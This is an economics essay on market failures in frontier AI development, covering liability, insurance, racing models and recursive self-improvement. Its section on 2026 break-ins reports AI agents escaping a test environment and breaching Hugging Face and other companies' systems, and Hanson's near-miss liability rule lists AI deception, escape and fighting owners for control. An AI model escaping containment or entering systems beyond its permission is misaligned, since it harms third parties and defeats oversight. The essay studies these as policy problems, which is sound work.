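# Market failures in AI development when progress is gradual and several firms compete

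## What a market failure is, and what gradual progress and several firms change

A market failure occurs when private choices lead to an outcome that could feasibly be changed to make some people better off and nobody worse off. Economists have used the term since the 1950s for problems such as polluted rivers, overfished lakes and used cars with faults that only the seller knows about. AI development may involve market failures because a few private companies decide how fast the technology advances and how much to test before each release, while the consequences reach far beyond those companies and their customers. The most relevant companies are frontier developers, which train models at or near the best available capability.

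### When markets work, and four reasons they do not

Competitive markets are efficient under fairly strict conditions. No buyer or seller can be large enough to move the price alone. Buyers must know what they are getting, sellers must be able to exclude people who don't pay, and every cost or benefit of a trade must fall on the buyer or the seller. When these conditions hold, the price settles at the cost of producing one more unit. Every trade worth more to the buyer than it costs the seller goes ahead, and no rearrangement can help one person without hurting another.

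An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people who neither made the decision nor received or paid anything for it. Suppose a developer earns $10 million by releasing a coding model a month before its security tests finish, and the early release costs other companies $15 million in break-ins. If those companies paid the developer $12 million to wait the month, both sides would gain, so the early release is a market failure. The wedge is the gap between what the decision costs the developer and what it costs society. Ronald Coase pointed out that the parties will make such a deal themselves, and the failure will disappear, when they are few, their rights are clear and bargaining costs little. But the victims of a break-in usually do not learn who they are until afterwards, so in this case nobody offers to pay the developer to wait.

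Public goods are things that people can use without paying for them or using them up. A published technique for making models harder to misuse protects every developer's customers, but the people who found it collect only a small part of its value, so firms do too little of that kind of research. Hidden information also causes market failure, because buyers who cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one pay both the same, and developers earn nothing extra for being careful. A seller with market power can hold its price above cost, so some customers go without a service they value at more than it costs to supply.

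### Bad outcomes that are not market failures

Inequality is not a market failure by this definition. If AI makes a small number of shareholders very rich, taxing them to pay everyone else may be excellent policy, but it leaves the shareholders worse off. Siegmann (2023) separates the two subjects in *Economics and AI Risk*, an early research agenda for economists. She treats the Windfall Clause, an advance promise by AI companies to give away much of any exceptional profit, as a matter of sharing benefits. She also leaves open whether AI suffers from a "dual-use market failure" because the same system can help or harm. People are dual-use too, she notes, and that does not mean the labour market has a problem. A capacity for harm leads to a market failure only if those who could prevent the harm at little cost have no reason to do so.

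A mistake that everyone shares doesn't count as a market failure here either. If developers, insurers and regulators all wrongly believe that a type of model is harmless, a regulator taxing the harm would set the tax at zero. The remedy is better knowledge. The distinction is less clear when nobody paid for the research that would have exposed the error, because that is the public-good problem at an earlier stage. Some economists also count systematic irrationality as a market failure, but taxes and liability do little to correct an error shared by the people who set them.

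The hardest category is harm that no feasible policy could reduce. Gan (2026) gives an example in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which models several labs choosing how much computing power to put into making their systems more capable. Slower research gives safety researchers more time to learn, but it also exposes everyone for longer to the dangerous systems already in use. When Gan sets safety learning to zero, slower research only lengthens that exposure. Competing labs would then not slow down, and a rule binding all of them would not require it. Even if the danger is enormous, the choice of speed is not a market failure, because going slower would add to the danger.

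Policies also have drawbacks, so the market outcome has to be compared with what a real government would achieve. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) cite critics who warn that intervention to slow AI could mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits. If a given rule would do that, the market outcome may be better than the outcome under the rule, though both are flawed.

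### Best for society and best for the industry

The social optimum is the choice that maximises total benefits minus total costs, counting everyone affected. The industry optimum maximises only the firms' joint profits. Several formal models of AI competition use the industry optimum as their benchmark, so the "coordinated" outcome in these models is best for the firms but not necessarily for society.

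Gan is explicit about this. His benchmark is the single research share, common to all labs, that maximises

joint payoff = e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Π + N·B).

Here H is the danger accumulated over the development period, so e^(−H) is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe during that period. T is the arrival date of the final technology, and r is the discount rate. Π is the prize for commercial leadership, and B is what each of the N labs is worth apart from the prize. The formula leaves out customers' gains and the losses of anyone outside the labs. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster affects the firms only by permanently ending both firms' profits. They add in a footnote that firms would find it easier to restrain one another if they bore any of the social losses.

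A hypothetical example shows how much the expected cost of a disaster can depend on whose losses are counted. Suppose three firms would each lose $1 trillion in a disaster, everyone else would lose $30 trillion, and arriving a month sooner raises the chance of disaster by one in a thousand. The expected cost of arriving sooner is $1 billion to each firm, $3 billion to the three together and $33 billion to everybody. If the month is worth $10 billion in profit, the industry should go ahead if it considers only its own interests, but society should do so only if customers also gain more than $23 billion.

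An industry that agreed on its joint optimum could therefore still be moving much too fast. It could also be moving too slowly, if customers would gain a great deal from earlier capabilities and the firms would capture little of that gain. The models don't show which is true, because they leave out both quantities. An industry free to maximise joint profits in every respect would also fix prices, which creates another market failure.

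### Three assumptions and what each one does

Three assumptions shape the analysis: progress is gradual, several firms stay near the frontier, and no system or firm takes control overnight.

Gradual progress means improvement in many steps over months and years, so that firms, buyers and governments can observe and respond. Early harms are then small, and people can learn from them. A court hears the first lawsuit over a faulty model while models are still fairly weak, insurers collect claims data, and a customer who has had one bad experience changes supplier. Much of the trouble in stories about sudden jumps comes from ignorance, which gradual progress greatly reduces, but it doesn't give firms a motive to act on what they learn. The developer in the earlier example still keeps its $10 million after learning that its early release cost strangers $15 million.

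When several firms compete, the leader cannot charge a monopoly price for long if its rivals can catch up within months. But a firm that slows down loses business to them. If a disaster would hurt all the firms, each considers only its own share of the losses that its speed makes more likely. A monopolist would consider the whole industry's losses, though still not everyone else's. So a policy that brings in more competitors may lower prices while making restraint harder.

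Assuming that nobody takes control overnight, courts can still award damages, contracts bind and governments collect taxes. Catastrophe remains possible, and Gan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's model both include it as a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that disaster happens given that it has not happened yet. Firms can lower that rate by going slower. Incentives work until a disaster happens, but after a large enough one there may be nobody left to sue, which limits what liability can do about the worst harms.

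Most of the standard market failures remain when progress is gradual and several firms compete. Firms still don't pay for the harm they do to outsiders unless the law makes them. They still have reason to race, buyers still cannot see how safe a model is, and rivals can still copy research that someone else paid for. Users can still adopt a system sooner than society would choose, although gradual progress gives them more chances to reverse. Market power weakens as leads shorten, but it does not vanish while so few companies can afford to train a frontier model. Two things do change. No firm wins permanently by being first, and people have time to learn about much of the harm that would otherwise have caught them unprepared.

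### How well the assumptions fit 2026

The most convenient measure of the pace of progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from more than 50 tests into one number per model. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that progress became 90 per cent faster in April 2024. Progress on this index has sped up without becoming abrupt, though its practical effects may not arrive at a steady rate.

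AI models now hold the lead only briefly. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then to June 2026, and the median one led for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led the longest of these, for 98 days. The Decoder, a technology news site, described this as the lead changing hands 17 times and took it as a sign of much fiercer competition.

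Epoch tracks the leading model, and a firm often overtakes itself, so changes in the leading model overstate how often the lead passes between firms. OpenAI's o1 took over from OpenAI's o1-mini, and together they led for 194 days. On the scores in Epoch's table, OpenAI later held first place for about seven months, from the release of o3 in April 2025 until Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November, and regained it some three weeks later with GPT-5.2 Pro. The runner-up is sometimes very close to the leader, which is better evidence of rivalry. In June 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, a difference well within the margin of error. These scores cover only released models. Fudenberg and Koh stress that companies hold more capable systems internally, and in their theoretical model, a longer delay before a rival can see those systems makes restraint harder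 to sustain.

Followers are also not far behind. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 index points. (At 14 points a year, 8 points would be about seven months, so four may understate the gap.) Epoch AI also reports that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

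In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, the economist DeLong concluded that if the top model's lead over the rest has really shrunk from 26 to 6 per cent, this is no longer a winner-take-all market. But the index has no natural zero, so percentages of it mean little. The short delays are better support for his view, though they do not show which firms will keep their customers.

Gradual progress is the assumption most in doubt. AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors, and if each generation speeds up the next by enough, progress could feed on itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how much would be enough. They ask when capabilities would keep accelerating with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or training compute. Their condition is that the product of three numbers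 exceeds 1:

- the growth of algorithmic efficiency relative to the growth of research effort, which they put at about 1 because both have roughly tripled each year;
- the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on Epoch's index;
- the response of the index to better algorithms, about 6.5.

The middle number must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent per point. To estimate it, they use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, so the estimate is ln(4)/16, or about 9 per cent per point. That is below the threshold, although they think the return has been increasing and call the calculation rough.

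The calculation is too rough to show whether the threshold is met. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, as in one of the estimates they list, the same formula gives a threshold of about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent. But they consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate. A survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a doubling would imply only about 4 per cent per point.

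Developers sound much more confident that the change is near. Cunningham and colleagues relay three such statements. Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in a test of research decisions in April 2026. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding work by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Both companies produced these measurements themselves. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that a system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. The contradiction is smaller than it seems, because Clark's forecast is about automation, while the 15 per cent threshold is about acceleration. Progress at a fully automated laboratory could still slow down if ideas became harder to find or chips ran short.

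Progress could also be gradual at first and then speed up. Gan borrows a scenario of this kind from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field in 18 months at full speed. The first half of that capability range takes about 15 months. The second half takes three, and Gan places three quarters of the danger there. These figures are scenario inputs, and published forecasts for the same stretch have medians of 9 to 18 months, with some chance that it takes many years. But on such a path, firms and courts would have more than a year of warnings and then three months to act on most of the risk. Cunningham and colleagues add that if the acceleration sustained itself, small technical gaps between companies could become large gaps in power, while regulation and legal procedure fell behind.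 Rivals, customers and courts could then no longer count on outlasting a seven-week lead.

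## Harm to outsiders, liability and insurance

In the example of the coding model released a month early, the harm to other companies had a known price. Most accidents are harder to price, because the developer decides how much to spend on prevention before anyone knows whether the harm will happen. The economics of accident law, which developed around cases involving cars, factories and surgeons, deals with this decision.

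### How much care a developer chooses

Suppose a developer spends x on care, which includes testing, security and waiting. Let p(x) be the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and let H be the harm to outsiders if one happens. The social optimum is the x that minimises

x + p(x) × H.

Spending on care should therefore continue until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected harm. A developer that bears only a share s of the harm minimises x + p(x) × s × H instead. It stops when its last dollar reduces its own expected losses by one dollar, which is when that dollar prevents 1/s dollars of expected harm in total. If the developer bears a tenth of the harm, it stops when its last dollar prevents $10 of expected harm.

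Customers will pay something for care that protects them but not strangers. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, considers this the main market failure in AI risk. He says in *The limits of liability* (2024) that developers and their customers capture most of the benefit of better capabilities while third parties bear most of the risk. Kolt (2024) likewise thinks the organisations building AI are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm it does.

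Tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, can raise s to 1. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, prefers strict liability because courts then don't have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field. A developer that already meets the negligence standard also gains from inventing a better precaution under strict liability, but not under negligence.

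Suppose a precaution costs $50 million and cuts the chance of a $20 billion harm from 2 to 1 per cent. It reduces the expected harm by $200 million, a net gain to society of $150 million. A developer liable for the full $20 billion would save the same $200 million in expected damages, so it would take the precaution even if no regulator required it.

### Where liability breaks down

If the developer has only $3 billion to lose, any larger judgment bankrupts it. The precaution then saves it 1 per cent of $3 billion, or $30 million, so it doesn't spend the $50 million. It would need at least $5 billion at stake before the precaution paid for itself. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Weil gives the example of a system that kills a million people. Once the damages exceed what the company and its insurers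 can pay, the company has no financial reason to care whether the toll is higher.

Strict liability does worse than negligence here, which is a problem for Weil's argument. Under strict liability, the developer expects to lose $60 million without the precaution (2 per cent of $3 billion) and $80 million with it ($50 million plus 1 per cent of $3 billion), so it skips the precaution. Under negligence, a developer that takes the precaution owes nothing after an accident. Taking it then costs $50 million, which is less than the $60 million the developer expects to lose otherwise, so it takes the precaution. But this works only if the court can tell which precaution was reasonable and whether the developer took it.

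The largest developers have far more than $3 billion. They can pay for many liabilities, but a major incident could still cost more than they can pay, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. They can therefore cover more harm than a start-up before running out of money.

Liability also deters less when victims struggle to prove causation. If they could prove their case only one time in five, even a developer with unlimited funds would save just $40 million by taking the precaution, so it would skip it. Weil doubts that election misinformation will often lead to a successful claim. He also doesn't think a court could hold a developer liable for publishing research that helped rivals catch up and so led the leader to rush out something harmful. But he expects most AI harm to be easier to trace than climate damage, so he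 prefers liability to a Pigouvian tax.

Delay also weakens liability, because the developer may have closed, spent its money or let its insurance lapse before anyone makes a claim. Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026) explains that policies covering company directors and professional errors usually pay only for claims made while the policy is in force. Some also exclude conduct before a "retroactive date". A fault that does damage slowly can therefore fall outside every policy the developer bought.

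The worst catastrophes would leave nobody to sue. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters for which compensation is not feasible. If he is right, ordinary damages deter only the smaller part of the harm. People who think catastrophe is much less likely would expect them to deter the larger part.

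### Hanson's case that law and competition will cope

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks failures of this kind are exceptions in a system that mostly works. His essay for Quillette, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), starts from the observation that innovation has mostly come in small steps, even when progress was fast. He gave some of the evidence in a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. In every academic field, the most cited papers account for a fairly small part of all citations, and the best locomotives improved fairly smoothly over time. If AI develops in the same way, many organisations will supply systems of similar quality and none will get far ahead.

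Hanson expects those organisations to behave as companies do now. He expects them to monitor their systems closely because testing is cheap, they are liable for damage and embarrassment, and their customers can go to a rival. The values a system acts on are visible in its everyday behaviour, and developers can also test it in unusual situations, especially for deception. When something goes wrong, he says, most of the harm falls on the developers and their customers. He compares the worst failures to military coups or to managers stealing from shareholders, which usually don't harm the rest of the world.

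Hanson also answers the worry that AI systems will be too clever to supervise. Economists have long studied agents who know more than the people they work for, and he says this research doesn't support the idea that the problem gets worse as the agent gets smarter. In his view, people mostly obey the law because they fear punishment and disapproval, so the institutions that restrain people could also restrain AIs that had no morals. He would rather deal with problems once they appear in concrete designs, when people know more and have more resources. That advice is much weaker if his 2019 estimate that human-level AI was at least a century away was far too long, though his argument about incentives doesn't depend on it.

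Some court cases fit his account. A court made Air Canada honour a discount that its chatbot had invented. Wolf River Electric, an American solar company, is suing Google for at least $110 million, alleging that an AI-generated search summary contained false statements about it. Liability works best in cases like these, where the harm is modest, the victim is known and the defendant can pay.

The weakest step in Hanson's argument is the claim that developers and customers bear most of the harm from failures. He calls harms like pollution rare, though whole branches of regulation exist because of pollution. But he concedes that where a failure could hurt outsiders more than the organisation responsible, the law should plausibly extend liability and perhaps require insurance. He and Weil therefore disagree more about how often this remedy will be needed than about the remedy itself.

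### Who paid for the 2026 break-ins

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Google has disclosed that its Gemini model entered three companies' systems during tests in May, according to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. LawAI also cites an Axios report that developers and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models did something an outside evaluator would consider problematic. Many of these incidents may not have harmed outsiders.

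Hugging Face had to contain the breach and got no automatic compensation. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for full records of what the agents had done and for $100 million of computing power. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July. Delangue wanted the computing power to build better defences, so the $100 million doesn't measure the company's loss. He chose not to sue, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). A Russian account of his CNN interview, *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), reported him as saying that his company has about 200 employees and neither the resources nor the wish for long litigation. By then he described the talks with OpenAI as good.

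If the talks produce a payment, it will be a Coasean bargain made after the event. Developers that expect to make such payments have a reason to take care beforehand. But a small company bargaining with a much larger one, in an industry where it needs partners, will probably settle for less than its loss, and most victims have less public sympathy than Hugging Face. A separate lawsuit seeks a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. OpenAI says the suit is without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Such an order could prevent future harm but would not compensate anyone for past harm.

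The victim's own insurance may pay. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), from the law firm Stewarts, notes that ordinary cyber policies apply to unauthorised access regardless of who or what gained it, and may pay for the response, data restoration and lost business. The company that ran the agents will find it harder to claim on its own policies. So the cost may pass to the victim's insurer, and then to everyone who buys cyber cover, reaching the developer only if the insurer sues. The developers also suffered embarrassment, and some paused work. Still, outsiders bore much of the harm, and Hanson's own concession covers these mistakes.

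### Extra damages for near misses

If courts cannot collect damages after a catastrophe, they could award higher damages for smaller accidents that resemble one, as Hanson proposed in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is the scenario in which a system improves itself so fast that its owners lose control. Hanson considers it unlikely, and wanted a policy that would help a lot if the risk is high and cost little if it is low. He argues that for every such disaster there should be many near misses, in which the system tries to hide its plans and fails, or gets free but cannot do much.

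His rule has strict liability, compulsory insurance and damages of

D = (M + H) × F^N.

H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed amount above zero, and F is a multiplier above 1. N is the number of these eight conditions that contributed to the harm: the system improved itself, was agentic, had a wide scope of tasks, deceived intentionally, had negligent monitors, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control of itself, or stole other people's property. If M were $10 million and F were 2 (both invented), a $5 million harm involving three conditions would cost $120 million, and one involving all eight would cost $3.84 billion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who puts the risk of foom very high, said that he could see the rule "actually helping" if it applied worldwide.

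Nobody knows the right values of M and F, and Hanson leaves them open. The conditions also separate cases less well than they used to, because many commercial systems are now agentic and have a wide scope of tasks. A routine accident would therefore start with N at 2 and four times the damages, unless courts read "contributed to causing harm" strictly. The rule also applies only when someone is harmed, so the owner of a system that tries to escape, fails and hurts nobody owes nothing.

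Weil ties punitive damages to the size of the risk. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. Ordinary damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. That is an expected loss of $2 billion, so each of the 100 participants receives another $20 million in punitive damages.

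The example leaves out the chance that a near miss happens and reaches court. A developer deciding whether to deploy will multiply the $2 billion award by that chance. If it is one in ten, the developer expects to pay $200 million for a risk worth $2 billion. Closing that gap would take a $20 billion award, which a developer worth $3 billion couldn't pay. Near misses are therefore useful for deterrence only if they are fairly common, which gradual progress makes more likely.

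Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, makes four objections:

- the idea is so novel that it may violate constitutional due process and would require a shift across all of tort law;
- harms that reliably go along with catastrophic risk may be hard to find;
- courts will estimate the link in ad hoc and inconsistent ways;
- developers will get such a noisy signal that they may prefer better lawyers to better safety.

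Weil accepts much of the first. Existing doctrine requires malice or recklessness, and courts dislike punitive awards that are many times ordinary damages (200 times in his example). He replies to the third that every policy on AI risk needs an estimate of that risk, and a jury makes its estimate after seeing how the system failed. But Reid Hastie and Kip Viscusi have argued that hindsight makes juries set punitive damages badly, because an accident seems more likely once it has happened. Lempert disputes their case in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*.

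Weil himself raises the more damaging objection, that the cheapest way for firms to avoid punitive damages may be to eliminate the small accidents that trigger them while doing little to prevent a catastrophe. An economic model by Chen et al. supports this worry. In the model, making firms pay more than the actual harm for ordinary losses can reduce excessive autonomy in AI products and raise welfare, even when it discourages research. A well-designed liability rule can give efficient results when research lowers AI's risks in general. But if firms can target research at the extreme risk separately, liability cannot achieve full efficiency, and direct regulation can do better.

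### Making rivals pay the rest

In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman proposes enlarging the pool of money instead. If one frontier developer caused a catastrophe that it couldn't pay for, the others would have to pay the excess, in proportion to how risky each was. He models this on the associations through which American insurers cover the obligations of a failed insurer. The companies might then watch one another, share safety techniques or, as large law firms have done, form a mutual insurer.

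In the example of the $20 billion harm, four rivals could now also lose $3 billion each. The precaution still saves the developer only $30 million, so shared liability gives it no direct reason to act. But the precaution also saves the rivals $120 million, so they could cover the developer's $20 million shortfall and still gain $100 million. The scheme makes this bargain possible because the developer can negotiate with four companies instead of thousands of unknown victims. Outsiders would still bear the last $5 billion of harm.

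The rivals can make the bargain only if they can see how careful the developer is, and developers have commercial reasons to hide that. Each rival would also prefer another to do the monitoring and paying. Companies that meet regularly to police each other's safety may find it easier to fix prices. A careful firm could also go bankrupt because of someone else's mistake. Friedman suggests estimating riskiness from inputs like computing power and AI revenue, but a fee based on those inputs would stay the same however much the developer spent on safety. Trout notes that American nuclear operators paid indemnity fees based on a plant's maximum power output, which encouraged no care beyond the choice of plant size.

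### Misuse, and whether dual use is a separate failure

When a criminal uses a model to do harm, both the criminal and the developer could have prevented it. Criminals often have no money or can't be found. If only they are liable, the developer has little reason to add even a cheap safeguard. But developers may withdraw useful products if they are liable for all the harm, including harm from crimes nobody could have foreseen.

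The essay *Where We Are Headed Part II* argues that for foundational technologies such as railways and power distribution, the United States set federal standards and removed or severely limited suppliers' liability for what other people did with the product. Suppliers stayed liable for their own misconduct. The analogy with AI is imperfect because a power company cannot tell whether a customer is using its electricity to commit a crime, while a developer that runs its model on its own servers can sometimes recognise a dangerous request and refuse it. The developer loses that control once anyone can download the model. Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold Meta liable if terrorists built a bioweapon with a modified version of a model it had released.

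Siegmann lists three ways AI differs from nuclear, chemical and biological technology. Many more parties develop AI, mostly for profit. It is much easier to copy, sometimes without the owner noticing. The threat is less well understood and could come from many more sources, including governments, terrorists and careless users. Controls on the older technologies mostly kept bad actors away from them, which she thinks will be much harder with AI.

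These differences make misuse harder to prevent, but they don't obviously create a new kind of market failure. A developer that skips a cheap safeguard because strangers bear the harm is in the same position as one that skips a cheap test. The best argument for treating misuse as a separate category is that developers compete. If a criminal refused by one developer can use a rival's equally capable model, the first developer's safeguard prevents nothing, and every developer could truthfully say this in court about its own safeguard. Only a common rule would then reduce the harm, so there is a coordination problem as well as an externality. This is a reason to leave Siegmann's question open.

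### What insurers did, and whether a market is missing

Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive for care in the original example. A fair premium for $20 billion of cover is $400 million without the precaution and $200 million with it, so a developer that had to buy cover would spend $50 million on the precaution to save $200 million. This works only if the insurer can observe the precaution, because otherwise it would charge the same premium either way. The judgment-proof problem removes the demand for catastrophe insurance as well as the incentive for care. The developer's own expected loss is only $60 million, so it would not buy the cover voluntarily.

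Over the past year, insurers have mostly moved away from covering AI risks. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from corporate policies, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion would apply to any use of AI. *The coverage gap* reports that AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording most American insurers use, published optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes three, which apply to different combinations of bodily injury, property damage and advertising claims.

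By contrast, leading cyber insurers are adding wording that expressly covers security failures caused by AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), though a $5 million policy might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. Some exclude events in which one AI failure hits many customers. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to the Hindustan Times report. In the same report, George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover but that it "doesn't exist on planet Earth". He sells such insurance, so he has a reason to overstate the demand. The broker Marsh called the exclusions a backward step.

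AI exclusions in insurance policies don't alone prove that a market is missing. Most concern businesses that use AI, not the developers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 90 per cent of insured AI risk is under "silent" cover, meaning policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it. A careless user therefore pays the same premium as a careful one. Replacing silent cover with separate policies that charge for AI risk would give users more reason to be careful, provided insurers sell them.

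Some risks are expensive to insure. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said insurers could absorb a single $400 million loss but not thousands of claims from one AI provider's error. Trout and colleagues report that three providers supply more than 80 per cent of deployments, so such an error could affect many policies at once. A high premium for this correlated risk reflects a real cost, and customers' refusal to pay it is not evidence of a market failure. But Trout and colleagues also describe obstacles that are market failures. For example, incident data and shared standards are public goods for insurers. They believe coverage in the billions is achievable by 2030 if insurers cooperate, though their lead author works for an AI insurer, which has an interest in that conclusion.

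They expect private insurers to manage catastrophes costing in the low tens of billions of dollars, though with strain, but not much larger ones. Trout had earlier proposed that the government insure developers and charge each a fee based on experts' estimates of the risk. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-backed compensation can leave profits private while the public bears the losses. Weil objects for this reason to copying the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped the liability of American nuclear operators. A risk-based fee would answer part of this objection only if experts could estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

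## The race to be first

A developer that paid for all the harm it caused could still have a reason to hurry. If it waits a month to finish its tests, a rival may release first and take its customers. Liability doesn't remove this pressure, because nobody can sue a rival for winning customers.

### Patent races and business stealing

Economists first studied this pressure in patent races, where several firms pay for research but only the first to succeed gets the patent. Gan builds on this literature, which goes back to Loury (1979) and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980). A firm in such a race spends more to raise its chance of winning. Some of that spending makes the invention arrive earlier, which can benefit everyone. The rest goes to business stealing, where one firm's gain is another's loss. If two firms with even chances each spend another $20 million and speed up equally, their chances stay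 even and the $40 million only makes the invention arrive earlier.

Patent races can still benefit society, because firms might otherwise do too little research. AI adds another problem, because a developer can also gain speed by giving up safety.

Suppose two firms compete for a prize of 100, which a disaster would destroy. The risk of disaster is 5 per cent, plus 10 percentage points for each firm that hurries. If both hurry or neither does, each wins half the time. The table shows each firm's expected winnings, depending on how often a firm wins when only it hurries.

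| Hurrying alone wins | Both careful, each gets | One hurries, it gets | One hurries, the other gets | Both hurry, each gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 47.5 | 68 | 17 | 37.5 |
| 55% of the time | 47.5 | 46.75 | 38.25 | 37.5 |

If a firm that hurries against a careful rival wins 80 per cent of the time, hurrying raises its payoff from 47.5 to 68. If the rival is also hurrying, hurrying raises the firm's payoff from 17 to 37.5. Each firm therefore hurries whatever the other does, and both end up with 37.5 instead of the 47.5 they would get if both were careful. Both hurrying is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing only its own choice.

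If only one firm hurries, it gains 20.5. It takes 30 percentage points of the prize from its rival, worth 25.5 after allowing for the 15 per cent risk of disaster, but loses 5 as its half of the damage from the extra risk. The rival loses the 25.5 and the other 5, so the two firms together are worse off by 10.

At 55 per cent, a firm that hurries takes only 4.25 from its rival and still loses 5, so both firms stay careful. Hurrying breaks even at about 56 per cent. The danger is the same in both rows, and only the value of being ahead differs. Liability could also make the firms careful in the first row, but only if each stood to lose an extra 205 in a disaster, more than twice the prize. A firm with less than that to lose would still hurry.

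### More teams and better information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models a similar race with any number of teams. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

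Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the other teams, where e is the teams' "enmity". A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster, so the race is winner-take-all. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins. A high μ means ability matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the cut gains it ε × s × e/μ. The cut costs it ε/n, because the extra danger matters only in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

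s = μ / (e × n),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Adding teams lowers s because each team then suffers less often from its own carelessness.

Every team would be better off if they all chose complete safety. Each of the n teams would still have a 1/n chance of winning, and the winner would always succeed. All the risk in this model is therefore a failure even when judged only by the industry's own interests. That result is too strong for real companies, because the only drawback of safety in the model is falling behind in the race. Real safety work also uses money and delays useful products, so companies acting in their joint interest would still accept some risk.

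Armstrong and his co-authors also found that better information can make the race more dangerous. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2 and e is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e. The leader therefore takes more risks when a rival is close behind. Teams that know nothing about capabilities can't react to a close rival, so they take fewer risks.

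More teams usually mean more danger, but adding teams can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only the weaker teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With μ at 6 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 2.1 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five.

The risk of disaster depends heavily on the winner-take-all assumption. With five teams, μ at 2 and no information, halving enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 60 to 20 per cent. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows that firms could lower e by promising to share the prize. Suppose the winner must give half of it to causes that every firm values 60 per cent as much as having the money itself. Enmity then falls from 1 to an effective 0.625, and a leader with a lead of 0.3 raises its safety level from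 0.3 to 0.48. In the paper's design, the promise binds only if every competitor signs. The Windfall Clause could therefore reduce a market failure as well as share benefits, if firms trusted the winner to pay.

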